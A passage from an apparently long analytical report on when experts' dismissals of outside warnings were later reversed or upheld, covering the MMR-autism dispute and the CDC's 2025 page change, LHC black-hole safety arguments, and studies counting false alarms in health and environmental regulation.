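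The study was not a randomised trial, so vaccinated and unvaccinated children may have differed in other ways. Most worryingly, parents who already have an autistic child might refuse the vaccine for the next one. Autism runs in families, so this would put more high-risk children in the unvaccinated group and could hide a real harm. Hviid and colleagues therefore looked separately at children with autistic siblings and at children with other risk factors. They also examined different periods after the injection, and found no consistent increase in autism in any of these analyses.

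Researchers cannot run a randomised trial, because they would have to leave some children exposed to measles. An effect too rare to show up in a large population therefore remains possible, and no study of any size could rule it out completely. Hviid nevertheless wrote to NPR that "MMR does not cause autism", according to WHYY's *A large study provides more evidence that MMR vaccines don’t cause autism*. In ordinary speech, that is a fair summary of a result this close to zero.

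### The CDC changes its page

The CDC had long told the public that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote its web page on the subject. *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the earlier position "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a link, and accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support one. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", remains with an asterisk. A footnote says it was kept because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

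The revised CDC website is weakest on MMR. It acknowledges that reviews have found no association "with a high strength of evidence", but says that the studies are observational and that Danish results may not apply to American children. Hviid told FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, that he saw no reason the Danish results would not apply. Studies of American children have not found a link either.

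Most of the page concerns other vaccines that babies get in their first year. It is right on the narrow point that researchers have not tested each of these vaccines separately for a link to autism. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines inadequate to accept or reject a link. Researchers have instead tested what critics suspected after MMR. Critics first suspected thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, then aluminium, which strengthens the immune response, and the number of vaccines given. FactCheck.org reports that the studies found no association for any of them.

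The page cites a 2025 Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which covered more than 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism. The CDC picked out a supplementary figure in which Asperger's syndrome was 67% more common for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born in certain years. The study's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of them would look significant by chance alone, and about half of those would point towards harm. One alarming result among 540 is therefore expected even if aluminium is harmless.

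The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link. Autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). Hviid called the wording "a reversal of the burden of proof".

Sometimes the people who say a thing is safe should have to prove it, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry argued about airborne spread. Hardly anyone had tested that route when WHO ruled it out, and opening a window was an easy precaution. The MMR claim is different because researchers have tested it for more than twenty years, and a parent who acts on it leaves a child exposed to measles.

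Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, which no new study had prompted. Former CDC leaders and current officials said the agency's career staff had neither taken part in it nor known about it, according to reports cited by FactCheck.org. Politics also led to a later edit. In July 2026, while the Senate committee was considering Erica Schwartz's nomination as CDC director, the agency added a sentence saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that Cassidy called this a "sign of good faith" and backed Schwartz, although the statement that studies have not ruled out a link remained on the page. Owermohle reported for CNN that Cassidy had discussed the page and personnel changes with senior health officials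 before deciding.

The edited page also still relied on a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

The Senate confirmed Schwartz on 5 August. Five days later President Trump ordered a reduction in the number of recommended childhood vaccines. He also publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, though the order does not mention it. Kennedy had promised to find the cause of that rise, but his research had missed its deadline and produced no evidence against vaccines (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*). The official American position has moved towards Wakefield's, but the evidence has not changed. Like the 1997 change in mammogram advice, this one was made under pressure and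 does not count as a reversal.

### Black holes at Geneva

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped machine, 27 kilometres around, at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Before it started in September 2008, some people feared that the collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth.

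The main candidate was a microscopic black hole. If gravity works as Einstein described at all distances, a collider would need roughly a million billion times the LHC's energy to make one. But some physicists had proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, which would make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. In that case the LHC might produce black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to vanish at once through Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 but nobody has seen in a real black hole.

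In 2001 the physicists Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg had suggested using black holes from colliders to test Hawking's theory. Critics pointed to this and asked how anyone could rely on the theory to protect the planet if it still needed testing.

A second fear was that collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. Under certain assumptions, a strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth. A third fear was that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

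The best-known critics were Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer in Hawaii who had raised similar fears about an American collider in 1999, and Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory. In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a writer living in Spain, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the LHC until a further safety review was done. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010. A group that included Rössler went to the European Court of Human Rights, which refused in August 2008 to order a delay. None of these courts examined the physics, so their rulings are not evidence for or against the warning.

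### The cosmic-ray argument

The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions have been happening in nature for billions of years, as cosmic rays (particles from space, mostly protons) hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars. When two LHC protons meet head-on, all of their energy goes into the collision. A cosmic ray that hits a proton at rest needs about 15,000 times the energy of an LHC proton to match that collision, because most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. Many thousands of cosmic rays that powerful reach the Earth every second. If such collisions could destroy planets, the Earth and the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

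The cosmic-ray argument works well against the fear about empty space because, if that fear were right, any sufficiently violent collision would trigger the disaster. The argument is incomplete for black holes. Whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and an uncharged black hole at that speed would pass through the Earth. Two colliding LHC protons travel in opposite directions, so their motions cancel out, and a black hole made there might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

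In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled this gap. They first showed that several different theories all predict that tiny black holes decay rapidly. They then considered what would happen if the black holes survived. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged, and charged black holes interact so strongly with matter that even fast ones would stop inside the Earth, so cosmic rays would already have left many of them there. Black holes from the LHC could therefore be dangerous when those from cosmic rays were not, but only if they quickly lost their charge and did not decay, which known physics makes very unlikely.

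Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that even this happened, and calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. If the extra dimensions were smaller than about 20 nanometres, it would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. If they were larger, it might consume the Earth quickly, but black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before the stars reached the ages that astronomers observe. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still, so both can stop a neutral black hole that would fly through a planet. They concluded that the black holes posed no significant risk.

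### How far to trust the argument

Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability of disaster, but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a law article on how courts should handle dangerous experiments.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. It leaves out the chance that it contains a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

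P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at 10⁻⁹. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The chance that the report is sound and disaster happens anyway is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under 10⁻⁹. The chance that the report is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. The total is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 10⁻⁶ amounts to 6,500 expected deaths.

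Serious flaws do occur in physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. An influential analysis of strangelets put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine, below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

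The American collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are harmless, because people can exist only on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the ages of planets and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the experts' conclusion held.

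Ord and colleagues then calculated how strong the LHC safety argument had to be. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

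The risk estimate therefore depends on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which nobody can measure. Ord and colleagues are right that a physicist cannot assume it is tiny, but a mistake in the safety argument does not itself make the collider dangerous. A disaster would still require black holes to form, survive, lose their charge and grow quickly, and the survival of old stars would need some other explanation. For that combination, 0.15% looks high, though this is a judgement and not a calculation.

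Ord and colleagues also give the best defence of the LHC. They recommend using independent arguments, since a flaw in one need not affect the others, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for providing three. If each argument had a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. If the chance of disaster after such a failure stayed at one in 1,000, the second term in the formula would drop to 10⁻⁹, or about seven expected deaths. The three arguments share authors and some of the same physics, so they are not fully independent and the gain is smaller.

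The LHC has run at high energy since 2010. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, humanity's survival since then is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a catastrophe. Better evidence comes from the detectors. Physicists have searched their data for microscopic black holes and for the extra dimensions that would make them possible, and have found neither.

### Tests of the outsider's own claim

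In both cases, experts worked out what would follow if the outsider's claim were true, then checked. If MMR caused much autism, vaccinated Danish children would have had more of it. If colliders could make dangerous black holes, old white dwarfs would not exist. In the four cases that ended in reversal, the experts gave their assurances before testing the assumption that mattered most. The checks on MMR and the LHC also used several kinds of evidence, and researchers published them in enough detail for critics to find mistakes, as Tegmark and Bostrom did with the earlier collider.

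The two dismissals also differed in timing. CERN had the argument about dense stars before it turned the collider on. British officials rejected Wakefield's claim in 1998, before anyone had done the large studies. They had good reasons to doubt a paper on 12 children with no comparison group, but they could not yet show parents a study that had tested the claim and found no link. The north London study appeared the following year.

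## Two counts of true warnings and false alarms

Two studies have compiled long lists of warnings, including scares that most people have forgotten, and their results at first seem to conflict. Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), judged 13 of 31 health warnings to be false. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics accused governments of regulating a trivial or nonexistent danger, and agreed with the critics in only four.

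### Mazur's 31 warnings

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, wanted to know whether anyone could tell a true warning from a false one when it first made the news. He took his cases from *Technology and Social Shock*, a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. The team wanted a representative set but had no strict selection rule, and it left out routine accidents and dangers at work.

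Mazur used 31 of these cases, from 1948 to 1971. A 2004 seminar notice from Resources for the Future, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, gives thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and birth control pills as examples. Mazur preferred old cases because scientists had already had about thirty years or more to find out whether the danger was real. He judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, then compared how the two groups had looked at the outset.

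The source of a warning was the best clue to whether it was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners.

Warnings also proved true more often when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other health scares. Mazur's *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (2001) suggests a reason. It shows that American opposition to fluoride in drinking water peaked in the early 1950s, in 1964 and around 1970. The first two peaks came when fear of communism and "socialized medicine" was high, and the third when the new environmental movement was worrying about traces of poison. The strength of the protest followed these larger fears, not the evidence on fluoride. At such times, a weak warning can find an audience that it would not get in a calmer year.

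Some warnings got extra coverage because journalists or the people behind them worked hard for it. Mazur found that these were true about as often as the rest, so heavy publicity is no reason to believe or dismiss a warning.

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about DDT and other pesticides, fits Mazur's signs poorly. Carson had some scientific training but was not a researcher at an institution, so Mazur treats her as a journalist and citizen. Her readers were also already nervous. According to a review of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* in the magazine *Resources*, they remembered a false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and a true warning about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Both of Mazur's signs therefore counted against a warning that helped to start the modern environmental movement. But Carson had built her case on other scientists' research,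 so someone who considered the source of her evidence as well as her credentials would have rated the warning higher.

With only 31 cases, a few changed verdicts could also make a warning's source a much weaker clue to whether it was true. Suppose 16 of the warnings came from ordinary research, 13 of them true, and 15 came from officials and campaigners, 5 of them true. This split is invented, but it fits Mazur's totals. The research warnings would be right 81% of the time and the others 33%. If new evidence then reversed two verdicts of "true" in the research group and two of "false" in the other, the rates would be 69% and 47%.

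### Verdicts that are hard to settle

The verdict on a warning can shift, as it did with fluoridation. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of a few cities, planning to compare tooth decay over ten years. In 1950, halfway through, it recommended fluoridation for the whole country. Conservative citizen groups protested that fluoride was a poison. Most commentators dismissed them as cranks, although some respectable scientists and doctors shared their caution.

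Mazur's 2001 review found no credible evidence that fluoridated water causes cancer. Campaigners against fluoridation had publicised a study in which American cities with more fluoride had more deaths from cancer, but the study had not properly adjusted for age, and cities with older residents have more cancer with or without fluoride. Mazur nonetheless called the early promotion of fluoridation "reckless". The health service had relied on crude comparisons between towns and on examinations of children who had drunk the treated water for only three or four years.

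The argument over fluoride is now about children's brains. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children whose water contains more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre tend to have lower IQs. American towns aim for 0.7 milligrams, and the programme had too little evidence to judge that level. As far as anyone can tell, the early protesters were wrong about cancer, but they were right that nobody had properly checked the long-term effects.

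In October 1969 Jacqueline Verrett, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said on television that chicken embryos grew deformed after she injected the eggs with cyclamate, a sweetener in diet drinks. The head of the FDA replied that cyclamate was safe. Two weeks later Abbott, which made cyclamate, released a study in which 8 of 80 rats developed bladder tumours after eating large amounts of it mixed with saccharin. The government then took cyclamate out of ordinary food and drink.

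*Looking Back* (Mazur and Jacobson, 1999) reports that about twenty further feeding experiments on animals found no cancer, and that two attempts to repeat the rat study failed. Scientists also stopped using chicken eggs as a guide to human birth defects, because a chick has no placenta. By 1989 a senior FDA official said, "with cyclamate we made a mistake". But each time researchers cleared cyclamate of one harm, someone suggested another, such as shrunken testicles in animals on high doses. Mazur and Jacobson conclude that it does not cause cancer or birth defects. That would make the warning a false alarm, and it fits both of Mazur's signs, since a government scientist raised it in an anxious decade. Hansen and his colleagues, however, decided that the question was still open.

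### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should act against a possible serious danger before the science is certain. Critics often say that it leads to many needless rules. To test this objection, Hansen's team searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected every case that someone had called a false alarm.

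They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if it met two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected danger, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real, which they set at 67% or more. To judge the evidence they looked first at international expert panels, then at national ones, and then at journals. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, list all 88 cases with their verdicts. Adding up that list gives these totals:

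| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Someone raised an alarm, but no government acted on it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics considered one possible harm and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
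| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one danger can create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | A government acted, and the danger was very probably not real | 4 | Saccharin |

Acid rain is in the top row because a 1996 federal assessment found damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains, although most American forests seemed unharmed. The team kept trade-offs separate because of cases like nitrites, which can form chemicals that cause cancer but also protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism. American officials cut the permitted amount of nitrites instead of banning them.

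The most costly of the four false positives was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

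Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning, until scientists concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It was slow to approve other uses even though later reviews found the food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to devastate the crop again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

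Hansen and Tickner argue that officials could hardly have known better in most of these cases. That is convincing for saccharin, since nobody then understood why rats were different, but less so for swine flu. One member of the vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Before the programme ended, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

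### Cox's criticism

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that Hansen's team had labelled many uncertain risks as real. In his view, they sometimes accepted a claimed statistical association as proof of cause, or treated the lack of a known safe dose as a sign of danger. In one case they took the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin in it was a real threat.

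They also used regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as if they were true values. A regulator might assume ten times the likely exposure and ten times the likely potency of a chemical, and so overestimate the harm a hundredfold. This makes sense for setting a limit, but it cannot show that the harm exists, because the same method would give an alarming figure for some harmless chemicals. Cox concluded that such criteria could hide false positives among the "real" risks.

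This is a serious problem for the 28 cases in the top row, but correcting it would not necessarily raise the total of four false positives. A case with weak evidence of harm would usually move to "the jury is still out", because the team required strong evidence of safety before calling a case a false positive. The team was also sometimes cautious about confirming harm. They filed BSE and variant CJD under "the jury is still out" long after British doctors had linked human deaths to the cattle disease. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

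### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 can both be right

Mazur started from alarming news stories and checked how many were true, while Hansen's team started from complaints about needless regulation and checked how many were justified. A false warning that no government acted on could therefore be a false alarm for Mazur but not a false positive for Hansen's team. The MMR scare is the clearest example. Hansen's team accepts that the large studies found no link with autism, but doesn't count the scare as a false positive because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

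Mazur also sorted every warning into true or false, while Hansen's team left 32 cases undecided. If all 32 of those and all 11 unregulated alarms turned out to be harmless, 47 of the 88 warnings on the team's list would be false, or 53%. Mazur's 42% lies between that extreme and the team's 5%. The real number is probably well below 47, because some of those 43 warnings were surely right. For example, one of the unregulated alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

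The two lists overlap, so their verdicts can be compared. Hansen and Tickner credit seven of the alleged false alarms to Mazur's book, but they did not accept any of them as false alarms. They classed mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG as real risks, and the cranberry scare as undecided.

Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false positives are few compared with *false negatives*, meaning real dangers that governments ignored. Their count cannot support this, because the two sets of cases were chosen in different ways. The European Environment Agency chose the false negatives for an earlier volume because each involved an ignored warning, while the 88 cases came from critics of regulation.

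### What would give the base rate

Neither count shows how often warnings that experts dismissed turned out to be right. Mazur's 31 include warnings from mainstream scientists that regulators acted on, and leave out any that never became news, such as a letter that an official read and filed away. Unreported warnings may be right more or less often than reported ones. Hansen's list is even less relevant, because all four of its false positives began with scientists or officials, people whom governments already listened to.

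Using Mazur's 18 in 31 as a base rate would therefore be a serious mistake. In the invented example at the start of this reference, a feature three times as common among right warnings as among wrong ones raised the probability from 5% to 14%. With 18 in 31 as the starting point, the same feature would raise it to 81%.

A proper estimate needs a list of warnings recorded before the outcomes were known. Researchers could use all the letters and petitions a regulator received in one year, or a random sample of them. They would note who sent each warning, what evidence came with it, and whether the experts dismissed it, checked it or acted on it. Other researchers who had not seen those notes would later judge whether each warning was right, wrong or still undecided.

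If 5% of dismissed warnings are correct, researchers would need about 460 settled cases to estimate that share to within two percentage points. If they could not settle about a third of the cases, as happened with the 88, they would have to start with about 700. They would have only about 23 correct warnings in which to look for common features. They could use old files to avoid waiting decades for the outcomes, if the office had kept the letters it thought were foolish.

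## Which features went with reversal

Mazur and Hansen's team studied warnings more than the experts' reasons for rejecting them, so their lists offer little evidence about which kinds of dismissal tend to fail. The six cases are a much smaller sample, but their records show what the experts relied on. The table compares the cases on six questions that someone could have asked during each dispute.

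| Case | Had the experts tested the worry? | Did the outsiders know something the experts lacked? | Did the judging body also have to reassure people or protect an industry? | Which way did new evidence point? | Did the specialists closest to the question change their minds? | How soon could a decisive measurement come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian sheep (reversal) | No, they assumed peat behaved like clay | Yes about sheep, no about caesium | Yes, farming | Towards the warning | Yes, after about two years | A grazing season or two |
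| British beef (reversal) | No, they relied on the record of scrapie | Very little | Yes, farming and the food trade | Towards the warning | Yes, when human cases appeared | About ten years |
| Surgery on newborns (reversal) | No, they relied on pinpricks and thin nerve sheaths | Yes, a hospital record and hormone measurements | Partly, doctors were judging their own practice | Towards the warning | Yes, though many already agreed | Months, at almost any time |
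| COVID-19 (reversal) | No, they relied on a wrong size limit and a comparison with measles | Yes, the physics of small particles | Yes, hospitals were short of respirators | Towards the warning | Slowly, and not all of them | Months |
| MMR vaccine (upheld) | Not in 1998, but from 1999 | No | Yes, vaccination rates | Away from the warning | No | About a year |
| Large Hadron Collider (upheld) | Yes, before the machine started | No, though they pointed to a real gap | Yes, CERN's own machine | Away from the warning | No | Before the machine started |

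### Whether anyone had tested the worry

In all four reversals the experts had reasoned from something they knew better, such as clay soil or scrapie, without checking that the comparison held. Their conclusion could therefore be wrong even if most of their reasoning was correct. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) gives the figures behind the three-week forecast in Cumbria. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days. On 13 May 1986 the ministry found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the fells, one and a half times the limit. On clean grass, a lamb at that level would pass the test after a week and be below 450 after three. The arithmetic was right, but the forecast failed because the grass on the fells was contaminated.

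Nisbet also reports that before Chernobyl, people had measured radioactivity on the coastal strip but not on the nearby uplands. That supports the farmers who thought the ministry had never taken the measurements they were asking for, rather than those who thought it was hiding them.

An untested dismissal can easily be right. If most warnings are false, experts who rejected every one without checking would usually be right, but their verdicts would add no information beyond the base rate. The officials who rejected Wakefield's claim in February 1998 were in roughly this position, though they had good reasons to distrust his paper. Anyone sorting cases at that time by whether the dismissal had been tested would have grouped MMR with the four reversals, and only the studies from 1999 onwards changed that. Of the six dismissals, only the one at CERN rested on a proper test when the experts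 made it.

### What the outsiders knew

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular signs of what is about to happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had spent his admiring the intuition of firefighters. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes broad agreement since the 1990s that this kind of expertise appears only under particular conditions.

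Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a serious infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found signs that were missing from the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for years and found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

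By this standard, a hill farmer is an expert on what happens to sheep when they are fenced in or short of grass, because he sees it every year. He gets no feedback on where the caesium in his soil came from. The parents in the MMR case had watched their children closely, but each had seen the onset of autism perhaps once, at an age when it would tend to follow a vaccination even if the two were unrelated.

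The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated" expertise. An anaesthetist sees within minutes if a drug has lowered a baby's blood pressure. But if the baby is paralysed, she may never learn that it was in pain. Her experience therefore teaches her a lot about the danger of giving anaesthetics but almost nothing about the danger of withholding them.

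Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who tested his hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he had picked out. Infection-control specialists had a milder version of this problem when they took each close-range infection to confirm the droplet theory.

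How sure the experts sound is little help in judging whether they will be proved wrong. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how reliable it is, so several weak facts that agree can make someone very sure. In Cumbria, Wynne found that the scientists' certainty made them less credible to farmers, who were used to things going wrong.

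In three of the four cases of reversal, the outsider had special knowledge. The exception was British beef, where Richard Lacey had no data that the government lacked. He saw that the absence of human cases meant little because the disease takes years to appear. A good argument from public facts can be enough, so a lack of special knowledge is a weak reason to ignore someone. The collider's critics also had a good point, that nobody had seen Hawking radiation, but physicists then produced an argument that did not depend on it.

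### Who was judging

In all six cases, the people who judged the warning had an interest in the answer besides getting it right. The agriculture ministry looked after farmers as well as food safety, health officials needed parents to keep vaccinating their children, and CERN was judging its own machine. Because all six cases share this feature, it cannot distinguish the reversals from the upheld dismissals, though people often cite it as grounds for suspicion.

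Such an interest makes the assurance less informative. Suppose a ministry would call a food safe 95% of the time when it was safe, and 80% of the time when it was not. Hearing "it is safe" would then multiply the odds that the food is safe by only about 1.2. The listener should stay close to what he already believed and look for someone with less at stake.

Nisbet describes how Cumbria's farmers came to trust the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body whose scientists lived nearby, talked plainly and admitted what they did not know. They also trusted the local ministry officials they knew personally, but they continued to distrust the ministry in London.

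### New evidence and the nearest specialists

New evidence increasingly supported the warning in all four reversals and went against it in both upheld dismissals. This is partly true by definition, since a reversal means that evidence led experts to accept a warning. The direction of new evidence is useful only if someone can see it early. With BSE, the sick cat of 1990 was a sign six years before the first announcement of human cases. With MMR, the London study of 1999 was early evidence against the warning. Critics of vaccines later moved on to mercury and then to aluminium, and having to change the subject of a warning to keep it going is also evidence against it.

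Whether the closest specialists changed their minds is harder to judge, because people often dispute who those specialists are. If they were upland ecologists in Cumbria and aerosol scientists in the pandemic, they had no need to change their minds. They held the right view from early on, but the bodies that gave the advice had not put them in charge of it. In the MMR case, ten of Wakefield's co-authors moved away from the warning by withdrawing the suggestion of a link.

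Specialists may also keep their doubts to themselves. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a research topic when its leading figure dies. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die, not when they are persuaded. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares about 3,000 narrow topics on which they had been publishing with about 31,000 similar topics whose leading scientist was still alive.

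After a star scientist died, their co-authors published about 21% fewer papers on the topic than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Most of the increase came from people new to the topic, who brought in more recent ideas from other fields. The increase was greatest among the most heavily cited papers.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked outsiders by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge someone so eminent. Their papers rose by about 13% after the death of a more heavily cited star, but by under 4% after the death of a less cited one, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The star's collaborators could still matter. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders published more after the death when few of the collaborators had sat on government grant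 committees, but there was no clear increase when many had.

If a single figure or school dominates a field, the silence of scientists in neighbouring fields is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they had left other work to enter the field. The study shows that other scientists cited the newcomers, not that the newcomers were right. It covers papers in the life sciences, not public warnings, and its outsiders are themselves scientists.

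Earlier studies cast doubt on Planck's remark, finding little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a new theory. The remark also doesn't describe these reversals well. British scientists took about two years to find their mistake over peat, and WHO took 21 months to call COVID-19 airborne, far too quickly for a new generation to have replaced the old one. The droplet theory also persisted after both Chapin and Langmuir had died.

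### How soon a decisive measurement could be made

The time a decisive measurement takes helps predict how soon a reversal can come, but not whether one will. The error about peat showed up in grazing sheep within two years, but human cases settled the question about beef, and nobody could have made those appear sooner.

In these cases, how quickly a warning could be tested did not predict whether it was right. Quick tests supported the warning about airborne spread and undermined the one about MMR. The survival of old stars showed that the collider was safe before it ran.

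A quick reversal requires both a quick test and somebody to carry it out, as surgery on newborns shows. Anand's first trial needed only sixteen babies and a drug that other doctors had shown in 1981 to be safe for them, but its results came out in 1987. The time a measurement takes therefore sets the earliest date for a reversal, and any further delay depends on how interested the experts are in making the measurement.

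A long period without cases is stronger evidence against a warning when the predicted harm would appear quickly. Five years without human cases of BSE was weak evidence, as Lacey saw. Five years of Danish records without an excess of autism would have been strong evidence against the vaccine warning, because autism usually shows within a few years of the vaccination.

### Ridicule, numbers and publicity

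Ridicule did not distinguish right warnings from wrong ones. Farmers painted slogans on Lacey's house, though he was right that BSE could infect people. Commentators also called opponents of fluoridated water cranks, and those opponents were wrong that it caused cancer.

Large numbers of supporters and heavy press coverage did not help either. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) explains why. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each time someone repeats a warning, examples come to mind more easily for others, who then find the warning more believable and may repeat it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this an *availability cascade*. Some people join because they know little and assume others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval,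 so people hear fewer doubts.

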